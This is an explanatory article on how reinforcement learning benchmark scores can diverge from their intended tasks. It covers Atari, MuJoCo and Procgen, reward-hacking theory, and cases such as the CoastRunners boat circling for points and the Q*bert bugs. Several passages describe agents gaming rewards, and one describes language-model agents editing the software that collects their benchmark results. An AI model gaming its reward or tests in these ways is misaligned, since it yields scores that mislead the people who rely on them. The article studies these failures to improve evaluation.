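# How often reinforcement learning benchmark scores diverge from the task they are meant to measure

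## What are reinforcement learning benchmarks, and what are their scores meant to show?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. It has produced systems that learned to play Atari games from the screen, make simulated robots walk and beat champions at Go, and developers now also use it on language models. Researchers compare RL methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of automatically scored games, simulated robots and other test problems. Some high scores have turned out to come from a bug in a game, an error in the simulated physics or a quirk of the scoring.

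### Agent, environment, reward, return

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small maze on a grid to teach experimental method, and it serves well for the basic terms. The agent is the program that learns to get through the maze. The environment is the program that runs the maze. At each step it takes in the agent's action, works out where the agent ends up, and returns an observation (here, the agent's position) and a reward, which is simply a number. In this maze the reward is 0 at every step except the one that reaches the goal, where it is 1. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action, given what it observes. One run from the start to the goal is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

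$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here T is the number of steps in the episode and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1; the lower it is, the less later rewards count. In the maze every term but the last is zero, so the return is γ to the power T − 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent that finds the goal in 15 to 17 steps gets a return of about 0.85, which is close to the best possible, and an agent that wanders for 200 steps gets less than 0.14. With γ at 1, meaning no discount, both agents get 1, so the score doesn't reflect speed.

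Most published benchmark scores are undiscounted sums of rewards, such as the points on the screen when a game ends. Many methods discount future rewards while they learn. Patterson and colleagues count this discount as part of the agent and say the reported score should leave it out.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course, says the aim of RL is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. Nothing else about the behavior counts, so if the designers want the agent to walk gracefully or play fair, they have to include that in the reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the task from the states, the actions and the rules by which one state follows another. The task consists of the reward function, the starting states, the discount and the time limit. One maze can therefore host several tasks, such as finding the exit,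 patrolling the corridors or avoiding the traps. The intended task is what the designers say, or plainly assume, a high score shows, and the reward function is their attempt to write that task down.

How an episode ends also shapes the agent's behavior. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes termination, which depends on the state (the agent reaches the goal, or the robot falls over), from truncation, which happens when time runs out. In its example, a car races over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses no reward when the car is about to crash just beyond it. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent has reason to drive as though more laps were coming, so it goes slower and more safely.

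### The main suites and their stated purposes

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, in an emulator so they can be used as RL environments. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues said they wanted to measure "general competency", the ability of one method to handle many domains without being tailored to each. They wanted test problems that were varied, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might meet in practice, and made by someone else to avoid experimenter bias. Atari games fit these criteria fairly well because there are over 500 of them, and developers wrote them for people to play.

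The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and picks one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. An episode ends when the game ends or reaches a frame limit. A few games need the limit. In Tennis, for instance, an agent could keep a game going forever by refusing to serve. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, picked at random from a list of 123 suitable games. They thought researchers should ideally run that final test only once.

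MuJoCo is a physics engine, software that computes how jointed bodies move and touch. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) presented a toolkit for comparing algorithms through a common interface, including a set of simulated robots that run on MuJoCo. They cared about how fast a method learns as well as its final score, since anyone with enough computing power can raise the final score. They acknowledged that Gym had no hidden test set, whereas organizers in ordinary machine learning can hide the test answers from contestants. A method could therefore be overfitted to the environments used to rank it. To address this, they asked users to publish code and a write-up so that others could judge the work. Towers and colleagues maintain Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which has eleven MuJoCo tasks, mostly locomotion and balance.

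Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, built a second set of MuJoCo tasks with scores that are easier to read. In nearly every task, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return lies between 0 and 1,000. The cheetah, a two-legged runner, earns reward in proportion to its forward speed up to 10 meters per second, so one that runs at a steady 5 meters per second scores 500. The intended task can be looser than its name suggests. For the humanoid, Tassa and colleagues list running backwards or sideways among the possible solutions. The suite remains in use. *V-Simba* (2026), on controlling such robots from images, reports results on 18 of the suite's tasks and leaves out the easy group as too easy.

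Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They were concerned that an Atari agent meets nearly the same situations over and over, which raises the question in every game of whether it has learned a skill or roughly memorized a route. Procgen has 16 Atari-like games whose levels an algorithm generates in near-endless supply. It is meant to measure sample efficiency, which is how much experience a method needs, and generalization, which is how well the agent does on levels it has never seen. The standard rule for measuring generalization is to train on 500 levels and test on the full range.

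Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and that closing the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new ones could take as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, which is roughly how Atari games work. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters put the levels in random order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

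### The human-normalized score

Raw scores do not compare across games. A point in Pong is a lot and a point in Seaquest is nothing. The usual remedy for Atari is the human-normalized score, which Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explain in their account of DQN (deep Q-network), the DeepMind method that made Atari the field's standard test:

$$\text{score in percent} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

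Random play gets 0 percent and the reference human, a professional games tester, gets 100.

In Pong, for example, the first side to 21 points wins, so the return runs from −21 to 21. The standard reference scores are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced an agent named DIAMOND that averaged 19.7. Its human-normalized score is (19.7 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 114 percent. Another of their agents, DreamerV3, averaged −5.5, so it loses to the computer opponent but still has a human-normalized score of 43 percent.

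Averages over games can also hide a failure in a single game. Simulus, a third method that Lu and colleagues reproduced, shows this in three of its games. It scores 118 percent in Pong, which is about as high as Pong allows, and 555 percent in Breakout, where the human reference is only 30.5 points. In Private Eye, a game of long exploration, it scores 0.1 percent, because the human made nearly 70,000 points and the agent made 100. The mean of the three is 224 percent, well above human level, even though the method got almost nowhere in Private Eye. Bellemare and colleagues had already noted that the median is less affected by such outliers, but the median here is 118 percent, which also hides the failure in Private Eye.

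Researchers also choose which human's score to use in the formula. Bellemare and colleagues warned that people often do not play for points and that they bring knowledge no agent has. Their reference player, a beginner, averaged 156 points in Seaquest, compared with about 42,000 for the professional tester. On a scale where the tester's score is 100 percent, the median world record is about 4,400 percent, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). Procgen uses no human score and rescales each game between two constants that roughly bound the possible return.

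### Two claims that rest on one number

People use a benchmark score as evidence that a particular agent can do a particular task, such as playing Pong well. They also use it as evidence that the method used to create the agent is a good way to make agents in general. The two claims need different evidence, and research papers focus mostly on the method.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, define a benchmark as a software library or dataset with shared guidelines for standard use and predetermined metrics for ranking algorithms. They contrast it with the simulator an engineer might use to prepare a controller for a real robot. The engineer wants the policy itself, whereas the researcher wants to know whether the method yields good policies and may well discard the policy afterwards. In their view, researchers seldom care about Atari for its own sake and use the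 games as a substitute for some problem that is harder to specify. If so, a method that does well on one benchmark should also do well on others with similar objectives. This did not hold when Voelcker and colleagues ran the same methods on two versions of a one-legged hopping robot.

Patterson and colleagues explain the difference between an agent and an algorithm by comparing them to laboratory rats. A single agent is like one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed is like a subspecies. Researchers run the maze experiment to learn about the rats. Rats of one subspecies differ, so testing one rat reveals little about the subspecies. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with the same algorithm on their simple maze, performance varied widely. A claim about a method therefore needs many training runs, and a claim that it is good in general needs many environments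 too. Lu and colleagues trained each of their Pong agents once, which is enough to show what those agents can do but is rather weak evidence for ranking the methods.

DQN illustrates a result about a method. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games and exceeded 75 percent of the human level in more than half, with the same network design and settings throughout. But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so no single agent played all 49.

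How much damage a faulty score does depends on whether it is used to support a claim about the agent or about the method that trained it. Suppose an agent piles up points through a bug in the emulator. The claim about the agent fails because it has not done the intended task. The claim about the method may partly survive, because the method did find a great deal of reward. But if one method outranks another because it happened to find the bug, the ranking is a poor guide to how the two would perform elsewhere. That is a serious loss, since these suites are best at comparing methods. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Atari and MuJoCo as effective for judging relative performance but opaque about how the learning itself works.

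### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability, or "construct", that it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work on psychological tests. Construct validity is different from reliability, which is the consistency of a test's results. A bathroom scale that always gives the same reading for the same person is reliable, but it doesn't measure intelligence. An RL score can likewise be perfectly repeatable and measure the wrong thing.

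*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) contains small experiments that each target one ability. In the memory experiment, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step, then only a step counter, and must give the matching answer at the last step to earn its reward. The score is closely tied to memory, since it is hard to think of a way to do well without remembering the signal. The experimenters lengthen the wait until the agent fails. DQN, which had no working memory in this setup, learned nothing once the episode was longer than one step. A2C, which they ran with a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step), did well up to 30 steps and was essentially guessing beyond that. Its training procedure passed error signals back through exactly 30 steps.

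A high Atari score does not guarantee that an agent has any one ability. The agents that Lu and colleagues studied each learn a world model, a network that predicts how the game will unfold, and practice inside it. One of these agents, DIAMOND, scored 19.7 in Pong. When Lu and colleagues froze its world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it, that policy averaged −9.6 in real Pong. Across the five agents they examined, the frozen models showed balls that vanished, paddles that disappeared and bounces that made no sense. Because a score's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it, DIAMOND's original score can be good evidence that it plays Pong well but bad evidence about its world model.

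### The same practice with language models

Luo and colleagues, who analyzed over 2,000 RL publications, describe a shift from games and physics toward environments made of language and software. The agent in these environments is a language model that writes text, calls tools or operates a graphical interface, and it is still trained to increase a numerical reward. The same two claims apply here. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports on a language model that its developers trained by RL in a purpose-built environment and then tested on five benchmarks outside the target task, including code editing and mathematics. Its scores on those benchmarks held steady or rose modestly, which the paper describes as consistent with transferable skill rather than mere adaptation to one benchmark.

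Scores for language-model agents are harder to interpret because the model works through a harness, the surrounding software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) points out that scores on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, change substantially when the harness changes and the model stays the same, so it is unclear how much of a score reflects the model and how much reflects the harness. Benchmarks may also have flaws that go unnoticed at release. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), many come to light only when a more capable model finds a shortcut that the designers had not foreseen. Fixing the benchmark then means rerunning all the older models or giving up the comparison with them.

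## When does a high score fail to measure the intended task?

### CoastRunners

Most players of the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI put the game in an internal benchmark for RL systems on racing games, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the outcome in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

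An agent playing a boat-racing game found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit the targets as they came back. It also caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. If random play scores close to zero, the agent's human-normalized score is about 120 percent.

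Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include this story among 26 such cases in *AI Finds A Way*. (They call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents.) They argue that nobody could have spotted the problem from the reward function alone. Giving points for items along a path seems a sensible way to make an agent follow it, and the agent can keep scoring without following the path only if the items come back. With a slightly different layout, or without the lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever.

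### Four kinds of divergence and how to test for them

A divergence is a high score that an agent gets without doing the intended task, or without having the ability that people take the score to show. The boat exploited a loophole in the reward: the game worked as its makers built it, but an agent could score highly without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in a StarCraft benchmark, whose designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemy shields recharge over time, so the agents let those enemies recover and then hit them again instead of killing them. To test for a loophole, researchers can record the intended outcome, such as whether the boat finished or the enemy died, separately from the reward and check that the two rise together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately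 from the training reward.

A simulator artifact is behavior that works only because of an error or simplification in the emulator or physics engine. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Rewarding forward movement may be reasonable here, and the fault lies in the simulated physics. Researchers can test for this by running the same policy in a corrected simulator, in a different engine or on a real machine, and checking whether the score stays high. The textbook also suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior, which helps distinguish a simulator bug from a bug in the learning code.

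Sometimes the game and its reward are sound, but the rules of the test are flawed. For example, if every episode in a maze starts from the same square, a policy can get full marks by replaying a fixed list of moves and ignoring its observations. This is a protocol artifact, a score that depends on rules such as time limits or identical starts rather than on skill. Changing the rule without changing the game, such as by randomizing the starting square in the maze, will expose the artifact.

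A shortcut is a cue that accompanies success in training and that the agent uses instead of the intended one. If a maze's exit always has a green door, the agent may learn to head for anything green. A similar problem can occur in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level, so going right and going for the coin earn the same return. Researchers can test for a shortcut by separating the cue from the goal, for example by painting a different door green, and seeing which one the agent follows.

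Some cases fit more than one category. Dharna and colleagues sort their stories into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but they admit that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. As a rough guide, they ask which of the two needs repair. In one experiment, agents played hide-and-seek on a plain with no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever. The researchers fixed this by changing both the environment, where they added boundary walls, and the reward, where they added a penalty for leaving the play area.

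### Poor local optima and overfitting

RL agents often settle on a poor local optimum, a policy that is better than any small variation on it but far from the best one available. A CoastRunners boat that learned to sit still to avoid crashing would also fail to race, but its score would be low, so nobody would be misled. Comparing an agent's score with that of a policy that does the intended task distinguishes this kind of failure from a score that doesn't measure the task. If the intended behavior scores higher, the learning fell short. The actual CoastRunners agent outscored the intended behavior, so better learning would not have helped.

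An agent can also exploit its training reward and still get a low benchmark score. Dharna and colleagues give an example from Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game. To encourage exploration, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent got stuck at a spot in the starting town where animated water and flowers kept changing the picture. Its training reward was high, but a count of its badges would have shown that it was making no progress. The score would have diverged from the task only if Whidden had reported the novelty reward as the score.

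Procgen compares an agent's scores on its training levels with its scores on new levels from the same generator. An agent that has overfitted scores lower on the new levels, but the comparison can miss an agent that relies on a shortcut, because the new levels contain the same cue. Overfitting becomes a protocol artifact when a benchmark trains and tests agents on the same starting states, because the test then can't detect it.

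### When two rewards are "hackable"

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition of the problem. It compares two reward functions, typically the proxy that the agent learns from and a true reward that expresses what the designers want. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

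$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ raises expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

In CoastRunners, let J₁ be the game score, with the human average set at 100, and let J₂ be the probability of finishing the race. Suppose policy π races like a typical human and always finishes, so J₁ is 100 and J₂ is 1. Suppose policy π′ circles in the lagoon, scoring 120 without ever finishing, so J₂ is 0. J₁ and J₂ are therefore hackable, since switching from π to π′ raises the score but lowers the probability of finishing.

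An imperfect proxy can still be safe if the agent has few options. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, whereas cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

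The pair of rewards becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, in half of all episodes, has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the owner's expected return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When all policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so expresses no preference at all. The argument is short for policies that may depend on the past:

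1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is indifferent between all policies. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Flip a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which of these two policies to play. As the probability of playing the best one goes from 0 to 1, expected return rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under both rewards.
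3. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as some mixture under J₁, say the one that plays the best policy 40 percent of the time. It also matches some mixture under J₂, say 60 percent.
4. The 50 percent mixture then beats π under J₁ and loses to it under J₂, which makes the rewards hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must be equal for every policy, and then the rewards rank all policies alike.

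The result also holds for policies that depend only on the current state, though the proof is longer, and for agents restricted to policies that are nearly the best under the proxy. With a finite set of policies, however, every reward has some unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor indifferent between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to that theorem. It also defines a counterpart to hackability for simulators, in which the reward stays fixed and the physics varies. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in reality. For simulators, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee an unexploitable partner of this kind.

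### What the theorem means for benchmarks

Almost any benchmark score is hackable in principle, since a score will rarely rank every possible policy exactly as the intended task does. Calling a particular benchmark "hackable" is therefore a weak criticism. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. It treats a tiny loss of true return the same as a large one. It also counts policies that score badly but do something wonderful, such as their example of solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which an agent is very unlikely to find.

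In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return. They built many small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They then optimized one reward in each pair, the proxy, harder and harder while tracking the return under the other, the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return rose at first and later fell. Nearly all the pairs must have been hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so most hackable pairs showed no such drop. The figure is not an estimate for Atari or MuJoCo, where people chose the rewards deliberately.

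A benchmark also compares only a handful of trained agents, so its score may rank them correctly even if it would misrank other possible policies. The only way to find out is to look at what the agents do. This requires a second measure that defines the intended task, which the makers of most games never wrote. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes an exception, a tiny version of the boat race on a 5 by 5 grid. Each move loses the agent 1 point, entering an arrow tile from the right direction earns 3, and the environment separately tracks net progress around the course without showing it to the agent. Stepping on and off one arrow gains a point every two moves but makes no progress, and an agent that learns from the visible reward alone discovers this strategy.

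*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers the earlier definition too restrictive and proposes one that depends on a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal human driving. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This is closer to what people usually mean by hacking, but whether a case qualifies depends on the choice of base policy. For example, the circling boat does worse than a human who finishes the race but no worse than a random driver who would never finish.

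### Is an exploit a failure?

An exploit is behavior that earns reward through a loophole in the reward or a fault in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues, all at DeepMind, describe two views of exploits. People developing RL algorithms want an agent that achieves whatever objective it receives. If they use Atari games to test such algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. For someone who wants a particular job done, the same behavior is a problem. The paper's example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the algorithm.

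They add that there is no objective way to separate such tricks from welcome surprises like Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts. Many cases are easier to judge than this suggests. The intended task in Go is to win, so Move 37 served it, however strange the move looked. Flipping a block clearly fails when the intended task is to stack it.

The algorithm developer's view gives some support to claims about methods, though not to a claim that OpenAI's boat can race. Suppose method A finds the lagoon and scores 120, while method B finishes the race and scores 100. If A finds the lagoon in most of its training runs, that is decent evidence that A is better at maximizing a given reward. Krakovna and colleagues expect a very good algorithm to find intricate unintended solutions that a poorer one misses. The score can then correctly rank the methods by how well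 they maximize reward while incorrectly ranking the boats they produce by how well they race.

However, researchers usually want to claim more than this, and A's lead comes from one lagoon. They could stop the targets from reappearing and retrain both methods. If A still leads, the exploit did not distort the ranking. Until someone does this, the result supports only the claim that A collects more reward in this version of the game. The defense is even weaker for protocol artifacts such as identical starts, because a method that memorizes moves can then outrank one that learns to react to the screen, which is usually the ability researchers care about.

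People exploit glitches too. Speedrunners, who try to finish a video game as fast as possible, walk through walls that the programmers meant to be solid. Hemmingsen (2020) argues in *Code is Law* that this isn't cheating because speedrunners treat the game's code as its physics and not as its rules, so a wall is passable if the code lets a character through it. Hemmingsen compares glitches to the Fosbury Flop, a high-jump technique that used ordinary physics in a way nobody had thought of. In the opposing view, which Hemmingsen attributes to James Newman, skipping parts of a game is like taking a shortcut that misses out half the race.

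Thinking of exploits this way is of limited help to the algorithm developer, because Hemmingsen also holds that a speedrun is a different game from the one the programmers intended. Speedrunners typically keep separate "glitched" and "glitchless" categories, so a glitched record is not mistaken for a record at ordinary play. OpenAI's 20 percent figure mixes the two kinds of play, since the human players were probably trying to win a race.

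Communities that keep high scores, which are closer to RL benchmarks, disagree about whether to allow loops like the one in the lagoon. Players call this leeching, which means repeatedly collecting points from the same source instead of getting on with the game. Twin Galaxies bans both glitches and leeching in its default category, according to Old School Gamer Magazine. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* allows leeching but bans glitches and scoring anomalies. The boat's score would be allowed under Atari Compendium's rules but not in Twin Galaxies' default category, and players know both sets of rules in advance.

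Such a rule is hard to write. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, distinguishes glitches, where the game mechanic is unintended, from cases where a player uses an intended mechanic to get an unintended result. The lagoon is a case of the second kind, since the targets reappear by design. Players of one Zelda game found "glitchless" so hard to define that they voted on which techniques to allow.

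Some benchmark designers now state what they count as an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark for language-model agents, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carries out the action and its commands show the purpose, as when it edits the software that collects its results. Agents may reuse public code. The auditors recorded eleven ambiguous cases separately, leaving them out of the count but publishing them with the audit data so that readers can recount using different criteria.

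## Which high Atari scores came from bugs, loops or the test rules?

### Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its color, and the level ends when every cube has changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a search method that dates from the 1970s. Each round starts from one policy network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. The program makes 798 copies, adds random noise to each and lets each play one episode. It then averages the 50 best scorers, giving more weight to the better ones, to get the next starting network. Because the program selects copies only by total score, it favors any behavior that raises the score.

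One agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues repeatedly jumped off the pyramid instead of finishing the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it before each jump, and the enemy followed and died, which earned points. The researchers at first thought that each kill earned enough points for an extra life. They later attributed the loop to a known bug, in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life.

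In the other strategy, the agent completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. The cubes started to blink, the second level never began, and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps.

This trick worked only some of the time. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network for 30 episodes, each starting with up to 30 idle steps, 22 episodes ended with a low score. Their best Q*bert agent averaged 263,242 points, about what eight episodes near 1 million and 22 low ones would give, though no single episode scored close to that average. Agents from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

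Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told BBC News that the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). In a hobbyist forum thread started by LS650 (2018), one poster suspected the emulator, while another remembered seeing the blinking screen on a real console. The trick also works on an original Atari console, so the fault is in the game's own code, not the emulator. A later poster guessed, without testing it, that an enemy's position keeps overwriting the timer that should end the level.

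The score is therefore no evidence that the agent can play Q*bert. The paper's main claim, that this simple strategy is competitive with a more elaborate one from OpenAI, still holds. It rests on 24 pairs of training runs, of which the simple strategy won nine, lost seven and tied eight. Only three of the pairs were in Q*bert, and the statistical test compared ranks, so a few enormous scores couldn't dominate the result.

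### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers collecting keys and treasure. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so most methods have almost nothing to learn from. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) instead trained an agent using one recorded game, which they played with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. At first the agent started each episode near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the recorded score, the program moved the starting point back a little, until the agent was playing from the beginning. The recording scored 71,500 points and the trained agent scored 74,500, more than any earlier published result.

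At one point in the agent's game a key reappears, which doesn't happen in the recording. The description accompanying OpenAI's code says the agent learned to "exploit a flaw in the emulator", but Salimans and Chen's paper calls the reappearing key "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explains that enough time had passed for it to come back. The paper's account is more specific, and nothing in it suggests a bug, so this case probably doesn't belong on a list of emulator exploits. The key also can't account for much of the score. Salimans and Chen credit the agent's lead over the recording to extra diamonds it picked up.

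A bigger problem is that the agent's score fell far below 74,500 when the experimenters disturbed its control of the joystick. It averaged 10,000 when the emulator repeated the previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame, and 8,400 with an occasional random action instead. Idle steps at the start made little difference. Salimans and Chen note that such disturbances hurt human players too, though anecdotally by less.

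### Memorized moves and sticky actions

Neither the Atari 2600 nor the original ALE had a source of randomness, so each game started in the same state and the same joystick moves always led to the same outcome. Testing under these conditions lets an agent score highly by replaying memorized moves, as it could in a maze with a fixed starting square.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem using the Brute, an algorithm some of them had designed to exploit it. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried and the rewards that followed. Since nothing in the games is random, trying a sequence once is enough to know its exact reward. The Brute then replays the best sequence and occasionally inserts a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the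 time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at step t, the action that the emulator carries out is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

A new action takes effect immediately three times out of four, and the average delay is a third of a frame. That is a small handicap for an agent that reacts to the screen. But a memorized sequence in which the joystick changes position 20 times has only about a 0.3 percent chance of running exactly as recorded, and a full game involves far more changes.

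Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN in five games, with and without sticky actions. These are the average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
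| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it scored far below DQN in every game. DQN's scores barely changed, apart from an 11 percent drop in Asterix. The scores of a third method, which learns from hand-designed features of the screen, fell by up to 19 percent, so sticky actions make some games a little harder even for agents that don't replay action sequences.

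Other fixes are weaker than sticky actions. Many researchers start each episode with a random number of idle steps, but these have no effect in Freeway, and methods like Brute still generally perform well. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones does break up memorized sequences, but in a game like Q*bert a single random move can throw the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can let go of the joystick in time. Several months before *Back to Basics* appeared, Machado and colleagues had also received a report of a Q*bert bug that needs a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

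The Montezuma's Revenge agent's score fell from 74,500 to 10,000 when Salimans and Chen added sticky actions after training, in a game full of jumps that need precise timing. DQN had a chance to adapt because Machado and colleagues used sticky actions in training as well as in testing. The fall shows that the Montezuma's Revenge policy was fragile, but it doesn't show whether the agent had simply memorized the game or lacked practice under the new rule.

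A separate dispute is whether training should be allowed to rely on determinism. Go-Explore, a method from Uber, set records in the hardest exploration games. Uber reported an average of over 21,000 points in Pitfall, where no learning algorithm had previously scored above zero. Irpan (2018) objected that its search for new situations relies heavily on an emulator that is either fully deterministic or can jump to any saved state. This concerned him more than whether the final policy had faced sticky actions, because he thought the developers could easily retrain it with them and report new numbers. A real robot can't return to a saved state, so a method that needs this may do well in Atari but be of little use elsewhere, even if its final policy is robust.

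### Time limits and endless loops

Researchers also disagree about how long a game may last. Machado and colleagues stopped each episode after 5 minutes, while many other papers allow 30. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that a good agent never dies in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro. Its score is then roughly proportional to the time allowed, so the same policy gets about six times as many points under the 30-minute limit.

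A time limit also hides differences between good agents. Three leading methods had almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out. The limit is easy to get wrong, too. The highest published score in Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues consider it almost certainly wrong, since it seems impossible to score that much in 30 minutes. Another paper contained the same kind of mistake and was later corrected.

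The researchers would prefer no limit on episode length, but some games would then never end. In BattleZone, a bug regularly left the game stuck, and 20 hours of random moves neither scored a point nor ended the game. They therefore end an episode after 5 minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in total.

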